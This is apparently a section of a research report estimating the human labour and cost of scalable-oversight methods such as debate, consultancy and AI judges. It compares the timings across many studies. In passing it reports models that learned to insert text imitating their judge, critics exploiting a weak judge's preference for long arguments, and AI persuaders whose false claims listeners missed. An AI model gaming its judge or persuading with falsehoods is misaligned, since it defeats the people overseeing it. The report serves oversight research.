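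Choosing judges by how well they agree, as in the short-story study, could exclude good judges on contested subjects. If 20 of 30 candidates share a belief, the other ten will disagree with most of the group even when they are careful and right. Selection would tend to remove them, which would raise agreement among the remaining judges without making their judgments more accurate. Recruiting a fixed number of judges from each belief group avoids this but takes more screening. Rahman and colleagues surveyed nearly ten people for every judge they kept, and a subject that divides people along different lines would need a new survey.

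## The labour figures compared in common units and at today's wages

The studies measured human labour in units that do not convert directly. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the size of its largest reported tree in assignments, Ought reported its later test on film reviews in judgements, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* gives sessions and rounds. The next table compares thirteen studies, in hours where their figures allow it.

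L marks a figure the researchers logged, meaning they counted it, timed it or fixed it in the design. E marks an estimate by somebody who worked on the study, D marks a figure derived by arithmetic from published figures, and NR means not recorded. Where a study compared debate with another method and their figures differ, the figures here are for debate. GPQA is missing because it produced questions rather than verdicts.

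| Study | People | Volume and duration | Hours per verdict or item | Judges per step or question | Training and selection | Agreement or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions in pieces, 2018 | 7–10 a session (L) | 7 one-hour sessions, about 50 hours (L) | At least 1–2 (E) | NR | NR | NR |
| Programming relay, 2018 | 103 (L) | 40 problems, 48 hours (L) | 1.2 (D) | None | NR | 4 of 40 solved (L) |
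| Album reviews, 2019 | Over 60 (L) | Over 150 hours a week (L) | NR | 1 (L) | NR | NR |
| Film reviews, 2019 | NR | 49 trees, 1,552 judgements (L) | NR | 7.5 (L) | NR | 69% right, after fitting (L) |
| Physics debates, 2019 | NR | 6 months (L), sessions NR | About 1, judge only (E) | NR | NR | NR |
| Book summaries, 2021 | At least 17 (D) | About 100,000 labels (L) | 0.03 per comparison (L) | 2 for whole books (L) | Hours NR | Nearly 80% agreement (L) |
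| Critiques of summaries, 2022 | At least 19 (L) | 15,000 critiques, 42,000 judgements (L) | 0.10 per summary (L) | 1 per condition (L) | Hours NR | About 75% agreement (L) |
| One-turn story debates, 2022 | 14 writers, 194 judges (L) | 14 questions a story (L) | 0.2 (D) | 3 (L) | 60 hours of screening (D) | 72% right on the harder half (L) |
| Multi-round story debates, 2023 | 19 (L) | 154 debates, February to August (L) | About 2 (E) | 1 (L) | Meetings, hours NR | 84% right (L) |
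| Story debates between models, 2023–2024 | 21 judges (L) | 6,476 judgements, over 1,000 hours (L) | 0.15–0.3 (D) | About 5 (D) | 5 weeks of pilots (L) | 88% right (L) |
| Critiques of code, 2024 | NR | Several months (L) | 0.8 per critique (L) | 1 per critique (L) | Hours NR | Raters preferred assisted critiques 60% of the time (L) |
| Code debates, 2024 | 5 judges (L) | 20 debates (L) | NR | 2.5 (D) | Experienced judges, hours NR | 16 of 20 right (D) |
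| COVID-19 debates, 2025 | 51 judges (L) | 448 debates (L) | 0.18 (L) | 3.7 (D) | 103 hours of screening (D) | 70% right (L) |

### What the researchers timed

Only four of the thirteen studies timed the work on each item, and all four timed one person judging or criticising something already written. No study in which people argued against each other recorded its hours per question. The two hours for NYU's multi-round debates come from a co-author's memory, and Barnes and colleagues gave only a round figure for how long a judge spent on a physics debate. Ought's totals for 2018 are better supported. It reported about 100 participant-hours split evenly between its two apps, which matches the 50 and 48 hours reported for the separate experiments.

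The hours in the table run from 0.03 to 2, partly because they count different people's time. Even for judging alone, the longest time is about 40 times the shortest. A judge in the one-turn debates spent at most a minute and a half on a verdict. Judges of debates between models took 9 to 18 minutes over stories and 11 minutes over COVID-19 claims. In the multi-round debates between people, the judge's share was 40 minutes if three people divided the two hours equally, and the physics judges needed about an hour.

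Labour per question was higher than labour per verdict because researchers collected several verdicts on some questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports an average of 1.45 human debates per question, so its 154 debates covered about 106 questions, at 2.9 hours per question. The COVID-19 study collected 3.7 debate verdicts per claim, or 41 minutes of judging. Debate between people took about four times as much labour per question as debate between models about COVID-19, and eleven times as much per verdict.

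### Hours that nobody counted

Most of the hours in the table exclude the reading debaters did beforehand, and all exclude management. There is some evidence of who did the management, but not of how long it took. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* has seven authors, three of whom recruited and managed the debaters and four of whom ran feedback meetings. In 2019 Ought had a chief operating officer in charge of running experiments, a contractor who helped manage the other contractors, and two more contractors who worked on its software.

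The labour figures also omit designs that failed. Before the NYU group settled on its rules, it tried debates in which the judge could not ask questions and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Judges were left with basic confusions, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. OpenAI's team tried questions about hidden texts before it chose physics problems. The *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* is unusual because it describes a design that its researchers abandoned, but it does not report the hours either.

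A developer starting from scratch would also have to pay for the trained judges and checked questions that some of these studies took from earlier ones.

### Why the accuracy figures do not form a ranking

The accuracies of 84% on stories and 70% on COVID-19 claims don't show that debate worked better in the first study, because the judges began with different amounts of knowledge. In 91% of the human debates about stories, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%, so almost everything they knew at the end came from the debate. Judges of the COVID-19 claims were right 63% of the time before the debate. They also could not see the sources the models cited, whereas the story judges could rely on every marked quote being genuine.

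The highest possible score also differs, and was about 92.5% for the story debates. Ought's answer key could be wrong too. Ought reviewed 21 wrong verdicts by hand and found eight in which the truth of the root claim was doubtful, so some of the "errors" may have been the expert's.

Agreement between labellers cannot be compared with accuracy because it measures something different. Differences in accuracy between studies mostly reflect how hard the questions were, but comparing two methods within a single study is still informative when both were used on the same kind of question.

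### The identity filled in for two studies

The identity for labour per question has four terms: reading (R/m), writing (D·w), judging (s·k·j), and training and management (T/N). For the 2023 story debates, reading is the easiest to reconstruct. The earlier estimate of 21 to 32 minutes per debate has a midpoint of 0.44 hours.

If the co-author's two hours include this reading, 1.56 hours remain for writing and judging, and nobody recorded the split. If the judge spent ten minutes on each of the 2.7 rounds, judging took 0.45 hours and writing took 1.11 hours, or 33 minutes per debater.

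Ought's depth-2 trees took an average of 31.7 judgements each, of unknown length. The table's figures are based on assumed times of two to five minutes per judgement and, for each of the two experts, four minutes to read the review and half an hour to write.

| Term | Story debate, hours | Basis | Depth-2 tree, hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R/m | 0.44 | Derived from estimates | 0.13 | Assumed |
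| D·w | 1.11 | Remainder of the two hours | 1.0 | Assumed |
| s·k·j | 0.45 | Rounds logged, minutes assumed | 1.1–2.6 | Judgements logged, minutes assumed |
| T/N | Unknown | Not recorded | Unknown | Not recorded |
| Sum without T/N | 2.0 | | 2.2–3.8 | |

Writing is the largest known part of the labour in the story debates. Even if judging took a third of the two hours, or 0.67 hours, writing would take 0.89. If the two hours exclude reading, the total rises to 2.44 hours and writing is further ahead.

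Judging took the most labour in Ought's trees, at about half of the total if each judgement took two minutes and 70% if it took five. Even at two minutes, each expert would have had to write for more than 32 minutes for writing to take longer than judging. Judging took so long mainly because of the number of judges. With one judge per step, a tree would have needed only 8 to 21 minutes of judging.

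Ought's analysis required at least four judgements per step. Ought collected an average of 7.5, partly because it wanted to give its participants a reliable stream of work. Four per step would have meant 17 judgements per tree instead of 32, and between 34 and 84 minutes of judging. A figure for labour per question can therefore include work that the method did not require.

Training and management could have taken more labour than everything else in both studies. If the NYU group spent more than 826 hours on training, software and supervision, that came to over two hours for each of its 413 sessions, more than the debate itself took. 826 hours is less than half of one person's working year, and the project took nearly a year and had seven authors. For Ought, 130 hours of this work spread over 49 trees would exceed even the highest figure for judging. Five people did the research and two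 others built the software, so they probably spent more than that.

### The price of two hours

The hourly rates reported in these studies range from about $16, for the COVID-19 survey in 2025, to almost $100, for GPQA's scientists in 2023.

These rates are what particular researchers paid, and none is a market wage for 2026. The figure for scientists is a single average across biology, chemistry and physics, so it does not show how pay differs between those fields, and it does not cover doctors, lawyers or programmers. The calculations below use $16 an hour as a general rate and $100 an hour as a specialist rate. Cost rises in proportion to pay, so a reader can double a current hourly wage to get the price of a two-hour debate. The last row, at $200 an hour, is only illustrative.

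| Who does the work | One debate | 10,000 verdicts | 1,000,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at $16 an hour | $32 | $320,000 | $32 million |
| Two debaters at $100, a judge at $16 | $144 | $1.44 million | $144 million |
| Everyone at $100 an hour | $200 | $2 million | $200 million |
| Everyone at $200 an hour | $400 | $4 million | $400 million |

The second row, which divides the two hours equally among three people, is closest to how debate is meant to work. The debaters account for $133 of the $144 cost. Replacing the lay judge with a specialist therefore raises the cost by only 39%, and replacing the specialist debaters with people paid $16 an hour lowers it by 78%.

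This calculation is not a forecast. It assumes every term stays at its value in a small pilot, and it leaves out training, management and the recruitment platform's fees. Those fees added roughly a fifth to the cost of the COVID-19 survey.

The hours may be a bigger obstacle than the money. Ten thousand verdicts take 20,000 hours, or eleven people working full time for a year at 1,800 hours each. A million verdicts take two million hours, or about 1,100 people for a year. Ought's participants, at their rate in late 2019, would have needed over two and a half years to reach ten thousand verdicts and 256 years to reach a million.

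At the 84% accuracy of the story debates, 1,600 of 10,000 verdicts would be wrong. A developer could reduce these errors by holding two separate debates on each question and accepting a verdict only if both judges agreed. If errors are independent, both judges are right on 70.6% of questions and both wrong on 2.6%. About 73% of questions therefore get a verdict, and 96.5% of those verdicts are right. Each accepted verdict then takes 5.5 hours of labour instead of two, and costs about $88 at the general rate or $547 at the specialist rate.

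Slight evidence supports treating errors as independent. The NYU group found that the outcomes of repeated debates on the same question were no more alike than those of debates in general. But most questions had only one or two debates, and a faulty question would mislead both judges.

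## Costs that should shrink in production

In the reconstruction of NYU's story debates, the debaters did more than three-quarters of the work. Language models can now do their reading and writing, and some of the judging too. As volume grows, a developer can also spread the hours spent on software and rules over more questions.

### Reading and writing

A model can read a short story in seconds, and any number of copies can then argue about it, so reading takes almost no human labour even if each text is used for only one question. Debates between models took 9 to 18 minutes of human labour per verdict on stories and 11 minutes on COVID-19 claims, at least 85% less than the two hours for a debate between people. Saved copies of a model also allow cross-examination without extra human debaters.

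Developers can also reuse human debaters' work as training data. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained a small model partly on 564 speeches from 97 of NYU's human debates. At two hours each, those debates took about 194 hours. In later training, the model wrote about 45,000 speeches of its own (nine in each of about 5,000 debates). If a person needed ten minutes per speech (an invented figure), writing that many would take 7,500 hours.

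People still have to set rules that keep the models arguing usefully. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. In early runs, the critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge, a weaker model, favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers consider this kind of exploitation of the judge the default result of training with debate. Finding rules that prevent it takes engineers' time, which belongs in the fixed term T.

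### Splitting up the question

In Ought's early experiments, people wrote all the sub-questions. In 2019, Ought tried to automate this step with the language model GPT-2. Its system split up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools had the latest founding date, looked up each part on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% correctly. In a second project, the model learned from human examples how to break down numerical estimates. To estimate the number of cells in a frog, for instance, it was meant to divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Its steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time, even though Ought had put the examples into a highly structured format.

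In 2025 and 2026, fact-checking systems such as *Reasoning-CV* and *ART* used language models to split up claims or write counterarguments. A model can also pick out the part of an answer that most needs checking. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed, giving reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

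*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same experiments, gives an example. A program had to build a tree of *n* nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees added up to *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only sums below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The minimum for three nodes is 5, but the program accepted the input, so the judge rejected the program. Here a model found the flaw, whereas in Ought's Most Interesting Branch a human expert had to find the question that would expose a false answer.

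This only works if a flaw in one step shows that the answer is wrong. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found models reaching correct answers through nonsensical steps, so a critic could refute a step without refuting the answer. They suggest marking such work against a rubric, a list of points that a judge can check separately. Asking for smaller steps does not guarantee better results either. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had their model write solutions in short numbered steps, without a critic, its accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly.

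These results show that people no longer need to write the sub-questions, although a developer still has to check whether the models' choices help the judge. They do not show how far automatic decomposition has improved on the 30%, because the tasks differ from Ought's.

### Judges trained on human verdicts

The self-play study tried Irving and colleagues' idea of training a judge on human verdicts. The researchers used 1,611 transcripts of debates and consultancies from two earlier experiments, each with a human judge's verdict and confidence. They trained GPT-4 Turbo to predict both, then used its probabilities to reward the debaters for persuasive speeches. Before this training, the model agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. Afterwards it was more accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

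The trained judge then scored about 20,000 transcripts while the debaters were learning (1,252 questions, two debates per question, four versions of each debate and two rounds of training). That is about 12 for each of the 1,611 human verdicts used to train it. At 9 to 18 minutes per verdict, people would have needed 3,000 to 6,000 hours to judge the 20,000 transcripts, compared with 240 to 480 hours for the 1,611. The study needed no new human verdicts to train the judge, because earlier experiments had already collected them. If the same judge gave a million verdicts, the ratio would be about 620 to one, provided that developers did not have to keep retraining it.

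A judge trained this way may also learn people's mistakes. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the human verdicts were wrong. The model could partly average out random mistakes, but it would tend to copy any that people make consistently. The model was right in 77% of debates, compared with 88% for the human judges in one of the experiments that supplied its labels. The debaters in that experiment were much stronger, so the gap does not measure how much accuracy is lost by replacing people with a model.

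Many experiments use a model as the judge without training it on human verdicts of debates. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models in place of people to reduce cost and work faster. They tested 128 questions on each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to models. At 11 minutes per verdict, having a person judge each of the 1,152 questions once would have taken 211 hours, and another 211 hours for every change to the rules or the judge.

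Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but it had little or no advantage on the other tasks. These results are for models from 2024, and the researchers suggested repeating the comparison with human judges.

Developers already use AI verdicts on a large scale. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the verdicts are used to reward models in training and to filter synthetic data, because human annotation is slow and expensive. Most of these verdicts are on answers, without a debate.

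Adding a critic can make such verdicts more reliable during training. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, the reward for each solution was the average of eight verdicts from the judge, which would take eight times the labour of a single verdict if humans gave them. Without a critic, the model being trained learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and did so in about 90% of solutions less than a third of the way through training. The judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the known answers.

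That training used no human verdicts. But the researchers knew that the judge had been fooled only because a computer can check the answers to mathematics problems. On questions without such answers, people would have to find another way to tell whether the judge had been fooled.

### One critique instead of several rounds

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a version of consultancy in which the proposer chose its own answer and defended it without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. They also reviewed how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the claims themselves.

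| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
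| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, while the last two are indistinguishable from zero. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the failures, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result for *n* = 0. The judge rejected the objection after drawing up a table of checks that included a special case for zero, which the program did not contain. Because there were only five pairings and the two conditions failed together, the experiment cannot show which condition matters more.

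Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. On the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. This agrees with earlier results from AI judges. One-turn and two-turn debates were equally accurate in the self-play study, and the number of turns had little effect in the 2024 experiments on nine tasks.

If this also holds for people, judges could read one answer and one critique instead of several rounds. Reading all three rounds of a story debate between models took about four minutes, so dropping two rounds would save less than three minutes. Judges might also spend less time weighing the evidence if the critique points to a single checkable claim, but none of these experiments timed people.

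Some rebuttals may also be worth keeping. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, a rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge, but it helped when the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning at length. A lay judge who cannot solve the problem may be more like the weakened judge. In NYU's debates between people, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round. A developer could show judges one critique first and add rebuttals only when the judges remain unsure. To use invented figures, if the critique took eight minutes to judge, the rebuttals took another four, and judges asked for them on 30% of questions, the average judging time per question would be 9.2 minutes instead of 12.

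### Software, rules and recruitment

The fixed term T/N falls as the same preparation serves more questions, and some preparation can serve several projects. Elasky and colleagues built their experiments on software that Samuel Arnesen had written for the self-play study, though they extended it substantially. Ought planned the second version of Mosaic to let a team run factored generation, factored evaluation or debate without building a new app for each.

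Recruitment takes less time per verdict when each judge gives more verdicts. The survey for the COVID-19 study added nearly seven minutes per session, averaged over the roughly 13 sessions each judge completed. If each judge had completed 500 sessions, it would have added 11 seconds per session.

The next table separates the time spent on software and rules from the time spent recruiting and training judges. It uses invented figures, in which software and rules take 2,000 hours in total, and each judge takes ten hours to recruit and train and then gives 500 verdicts.

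| Verdicts | Judges | Software and rules, minutes per verdict | Recruitment and training, minutes per verdict | T/N, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 120 | 1.2 | 121.2 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 12 | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Preparation takes far longer than judging when only a thousand verdicts are collected. At a million verdicts, it takes little more than a minute per verdict, nearly all of it spent recruiting and training judges. Collecting more verdicts cannot reduce preparation below 1.2 minutes per verdict unless judges stay longer or models replace some of them.

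The table also assumes that the same rules work for every question. Elasky and colleagues found that a simpler instruction to the judge cut the gain on one pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because consultancy improved. They recommend testing a small set of questions with known answers before using debate on a new kind of task, which adds some fixed labour for each kind.

### Checking a sample

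The main doubt about these savings is that an AI judge may only replace the work of judging with the work of checking the judge. Some of that checking can be automated too, but this limits what it measures. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 test items, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model.

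But people need to check only a random sample, and its size depends on the precision required, not on how many verdicts there are. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the number of verdicts to check is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, requires a sample of 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 verdicts. That is 18% of 10,000 verdicts but less than 0.2% of a million. At 29 minutes each, the median that clinicians reported for checking medical questions, the sample would take about 880 hours to check. Having people judge all million debates at 11 minutes each would take more than 180,000 hours.

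Halving the margin of error to half a percentage point takes four times as many checks, about 7,300. More checks are also needed for a better judge if the margin is to stay proportional to the error rate. Estimating an error rate of 1% to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500.

A single sample is enough only if the developer needs a single average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can be biased when a judge performs unevenly across the material. A judge might be wrong on 2% of programming questions and 20% of medical ones, yet its overall error rate would look low if most questions were about programming. Separate estimates for ten subjects, each with the same margin of error, would take about ten times as many checks.

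The human checkers also have to be more reliable than the AI judge. Suppose the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the checkers are wrong 12% of the time, and their errors are independent. On questions with two possible answers, they will disagree 0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12 = 15.8% of the time, mostly because the checker is wrong. If the checkers' error rate is known exactly, a statistician can still estimate the judge's, but the sample has to grow to almost 8,900. It may therefore be cheaper to pay specialists for fewer, better checks, if there are specialists who can settle the question.

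Human checks can also correct totals based on AI verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a large set of AI verdicts combined with a smaller set that people have also labelled. Both are needed because the AI verdicts alone give a biased estimate and the smaller set is too small to give a precise one. Suppose the smaller set shows that an AI judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If the judge accepts 62% of all answers, then 60% of all answers are good, because 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses rates estimated this way to test a model while controlling the risk of a false positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected estimate can be more precise than one from human labels alone, especially when the judge is accurate and about half the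 answers are good.

These corrections adjust totals but don't change individual verdicts. At a 5% error rate, about 50,000 of a million verdicts would be wrong, and checking 1,825 of the million would find about 91 of those errors.

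## Costs that should persist or grow in production

Even when an AI judge gives most of the verdicts, people still have to check a sample of them, and on some questions they must first work out the right answer. Some of the work behind each human judgement will probably take longer as AI output becomes longer, harder and more persuasive.

### Reading time, panels and fresh judges

The time a person needs to read and judge one step (*j* in the identity for labour per question) is likely to stay about the same. Judges of debates between models took about 10 to 20 minutes per verdict, even though the models had done all the research and writing. OpenAI's labellers found more flaws when they saw model-written critiques, but they spent just as long on each summary.

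A single claim can take a long time to check. This weakens the main reason to expect human labour to fall, which is that a critic can direct the judge to one claim. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four AI systems on ten research problems in mathematics with unpublished solutions. The systems often set out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. One proof assumed that a published result held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The two statements differ by one word, and Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

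Each step should also still need several judges (*k*), because individual judges make mistakes that a vote can correct. First Proof assigned two or three referees to each AI-written proof. A developer can save some of this labour by calling a third judge only when the first two disagree. If two judges agree on 75% of two-answer questions, as OpenAI's labellers did, the average falls from three judges to 2.25 and every majority verdict stays the same. Each question still needs at least two judges under this rule.

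Researchers needed judges who did not already know the answer in order to create an expertise gap. In ordinary production, a judge who knows the answer gives a better verdict, so a developer needs uninformed judges only to test whether people can judge questions beyond their knowledge. Judges remember the questions they have seen, so repeating a test with the same questions requires new judges.

Suppose a developer has 500 test questions and 30 judges, and wants three verdicts on each question for every version of the system. If the questions are unrelated, each judge can judge all 500, which gives 15,000 verdicts, enough to test ten versions. If every ten questions share a text, and judges can't return to a text they have seen, each judge can judge only 50 questions. That gives 1,500 verdicts, enough for one version. Recruiting new judges solves this, and lay judges are fairly cheap to find,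 at $29 each in the COVID-19 study.

### Answers that a developer can trust

These tests also need questions with known answers, and good ones are likely to take more labour to produce as AI systems take on harder tasks. Each of GPQA's most reliable questions took an estimated 5.5 hours or so to produce. Audits in 2026 found many errors in two harder tests.

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review. It released the corrected version a month later. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and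 removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". Correcting them raised every model's score but left the rankings similar. A faulty answer key therefore does limited harm to someone who only wants to know which model is best, but more to a developer validating judges, who needs the error rate itself and may mistake errors in the key for errors by the judge.

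The second audit concerned SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks drawn automatically from the history of real software projects. A model has to add a feature, and its code must pass tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a check of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34% of the set. A parallel review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found 200. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, while others were so loose that an incomplete solution could pass.

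Five reviews of each of the 286 tasks make 1,430 reviews, which would have taken 715 hours at half an hour each (an invented figure). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of the test. The engineers saw only the flagged tasks, so they could not have caught any flaws that the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's "broken" is a broader category that also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

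Checked answers also go out of date. OpenAI released an earlier test, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 after trying to remove faulty tasks. It stopped recommending the test eighteen months later, partly because the tasks had increasingly leaked into models' training data (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

Human completion times are harder to collect for longer tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. By January 2026, the collection in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the earlier 14, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16%.

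METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports using experts' estimates or times from quality checks for tasks without reliable human times. These timings show how much labour a direct human comparison requires, though they don't provide answer keys. If the estimates are right, completing each of the other 26 long tasks once would take at least 208 hours in total. Failed attempts would add more time, because METR's averages include only successful ones.

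The same growth applies to checking AI judges. At 29 minutes per verdict, checking the earlier sample of 1,825 verdicts takes about 880 hours. At eight hours per verdict, it would take 14,600 hours, or about eight people working full time for a year.

AI systems can reduce some of this labour. OpenAI argues that flaws in tests have recently become easier to find because models can inspect instructions, tests and failed attempts in depth. Because of its filter, engineers did not have to review 61% of the tasks. The FrontierMath review also began with AI flags. People still made the final decisions in both audits.

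In mathematics, software can sometimes check an entire proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 unsolved problems for which AI systems must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step. No referee has to read the proof, but someone has to check that the Lean version of the problem matches the original. AI had translated 18 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI was still looking for experts to review those translations. Formal proofs can also be very long. One 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. For another set of open problems, described in *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI counts a solution only after a mathematician has confirmed it, even if an automatic verifier has accepted it.

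The First Proof results suggest what checking costs without such a tool. Thirty mathematicians graded 39 proofs, mostly at a two-day meeting. If each worked eight hours a day, they would have spent 480 hours in total, or about 12.3 hours per proof, which comes to about $1,230 at the specialist rate of $100 an hour. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the cheapest system, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, attempted all ten problems for $117, so checking one of its answers would have cost about 100 times as much as producing it. The most expensive system cost $480 per problem, less than half the estimated cost of checking.

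### Judges facing more persuasive debaters

Training judges could also become a recurring cost. Judges learn to handle the tactics they meet in practice. NYU's judges, for example, learned to ask for the text around a quote. But a new model may use tactics they have never seen. Recent evidence also shows models have become very persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first study, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than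 a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Coaching did not close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions, using a tool that let them argue with the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said instead. Their effect on listeners rose by one point, which could be due to chance. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters.

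The researchers think the AI's advantage comes mainly from the number of factual claims it makes, about 37 per conversation without the limit and 12 with it. Listeners were poor at noticing which claims were false. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied (*r* = 0.05), and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. If a judge spent one minute (an invented figure) checking each claim, checking a conversation would take 37 minutes without the limit and 12 with it.

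This setting differs from debate in ways that matter for the cost. Its conversations are closer to consultancy, since each listener heard one side, with no opponent to point out a false claim. The listeners gave opinions on policies that have no agreed right answer, and nobody scored them for accuracy. Only the persuaders received coaching, so the study does not show whether training would have protected a judge.

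In a debate, both the honest and dishonest sides become more persuasive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, at least on stories with verified quotes. Limiting words is also a defence that takes less work than training, but it leaves the honest debater less room to refute a false claim.

None of the debate studies measured how quickly trained judges lose accuracy as debaters improve, so the time needed to refresh their training can only be illustrated. In the earlier invented example, recruiting and training a judge took ten hours, or 1.2 minutes for each of 500 verdicts. If the developer introduces six new models while the judge is working, and each requires two hours of practice, that adds 12 hours and raises recruitment and training to 2.6 minutes per verdict. This is still small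 compared with the 11 minutes of judging.

Practice also uses up trusted questions, because judges cannot get useful feedback without known answers. If each session used 20 questions, the six sessions would need 120 that the judge had never seen. All the judges could use the same 120, so a larger workforce would not need more.

A judge who hears hundreds of arguments about one subject may also gradually form opinions that affect later verdicts, and might then need to be replaced rather than retrained. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 but had not disappeared.

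### More work than reviewers can read

If people have to approve every piece of AI output, the hours they spend on approval will rise with the volume of output. The best evidence of what happens in practice comes from software, where colleagues normally review each proposed change (a pull request) before merging it into a program.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers adopted the AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

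Output per active developer doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, though only part of the increase can be attributed to AI. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. The next table shows how the company handled the extra load. Its last column multiplies the change in each share by the growth in volume, assuming that the figures cover the same months.

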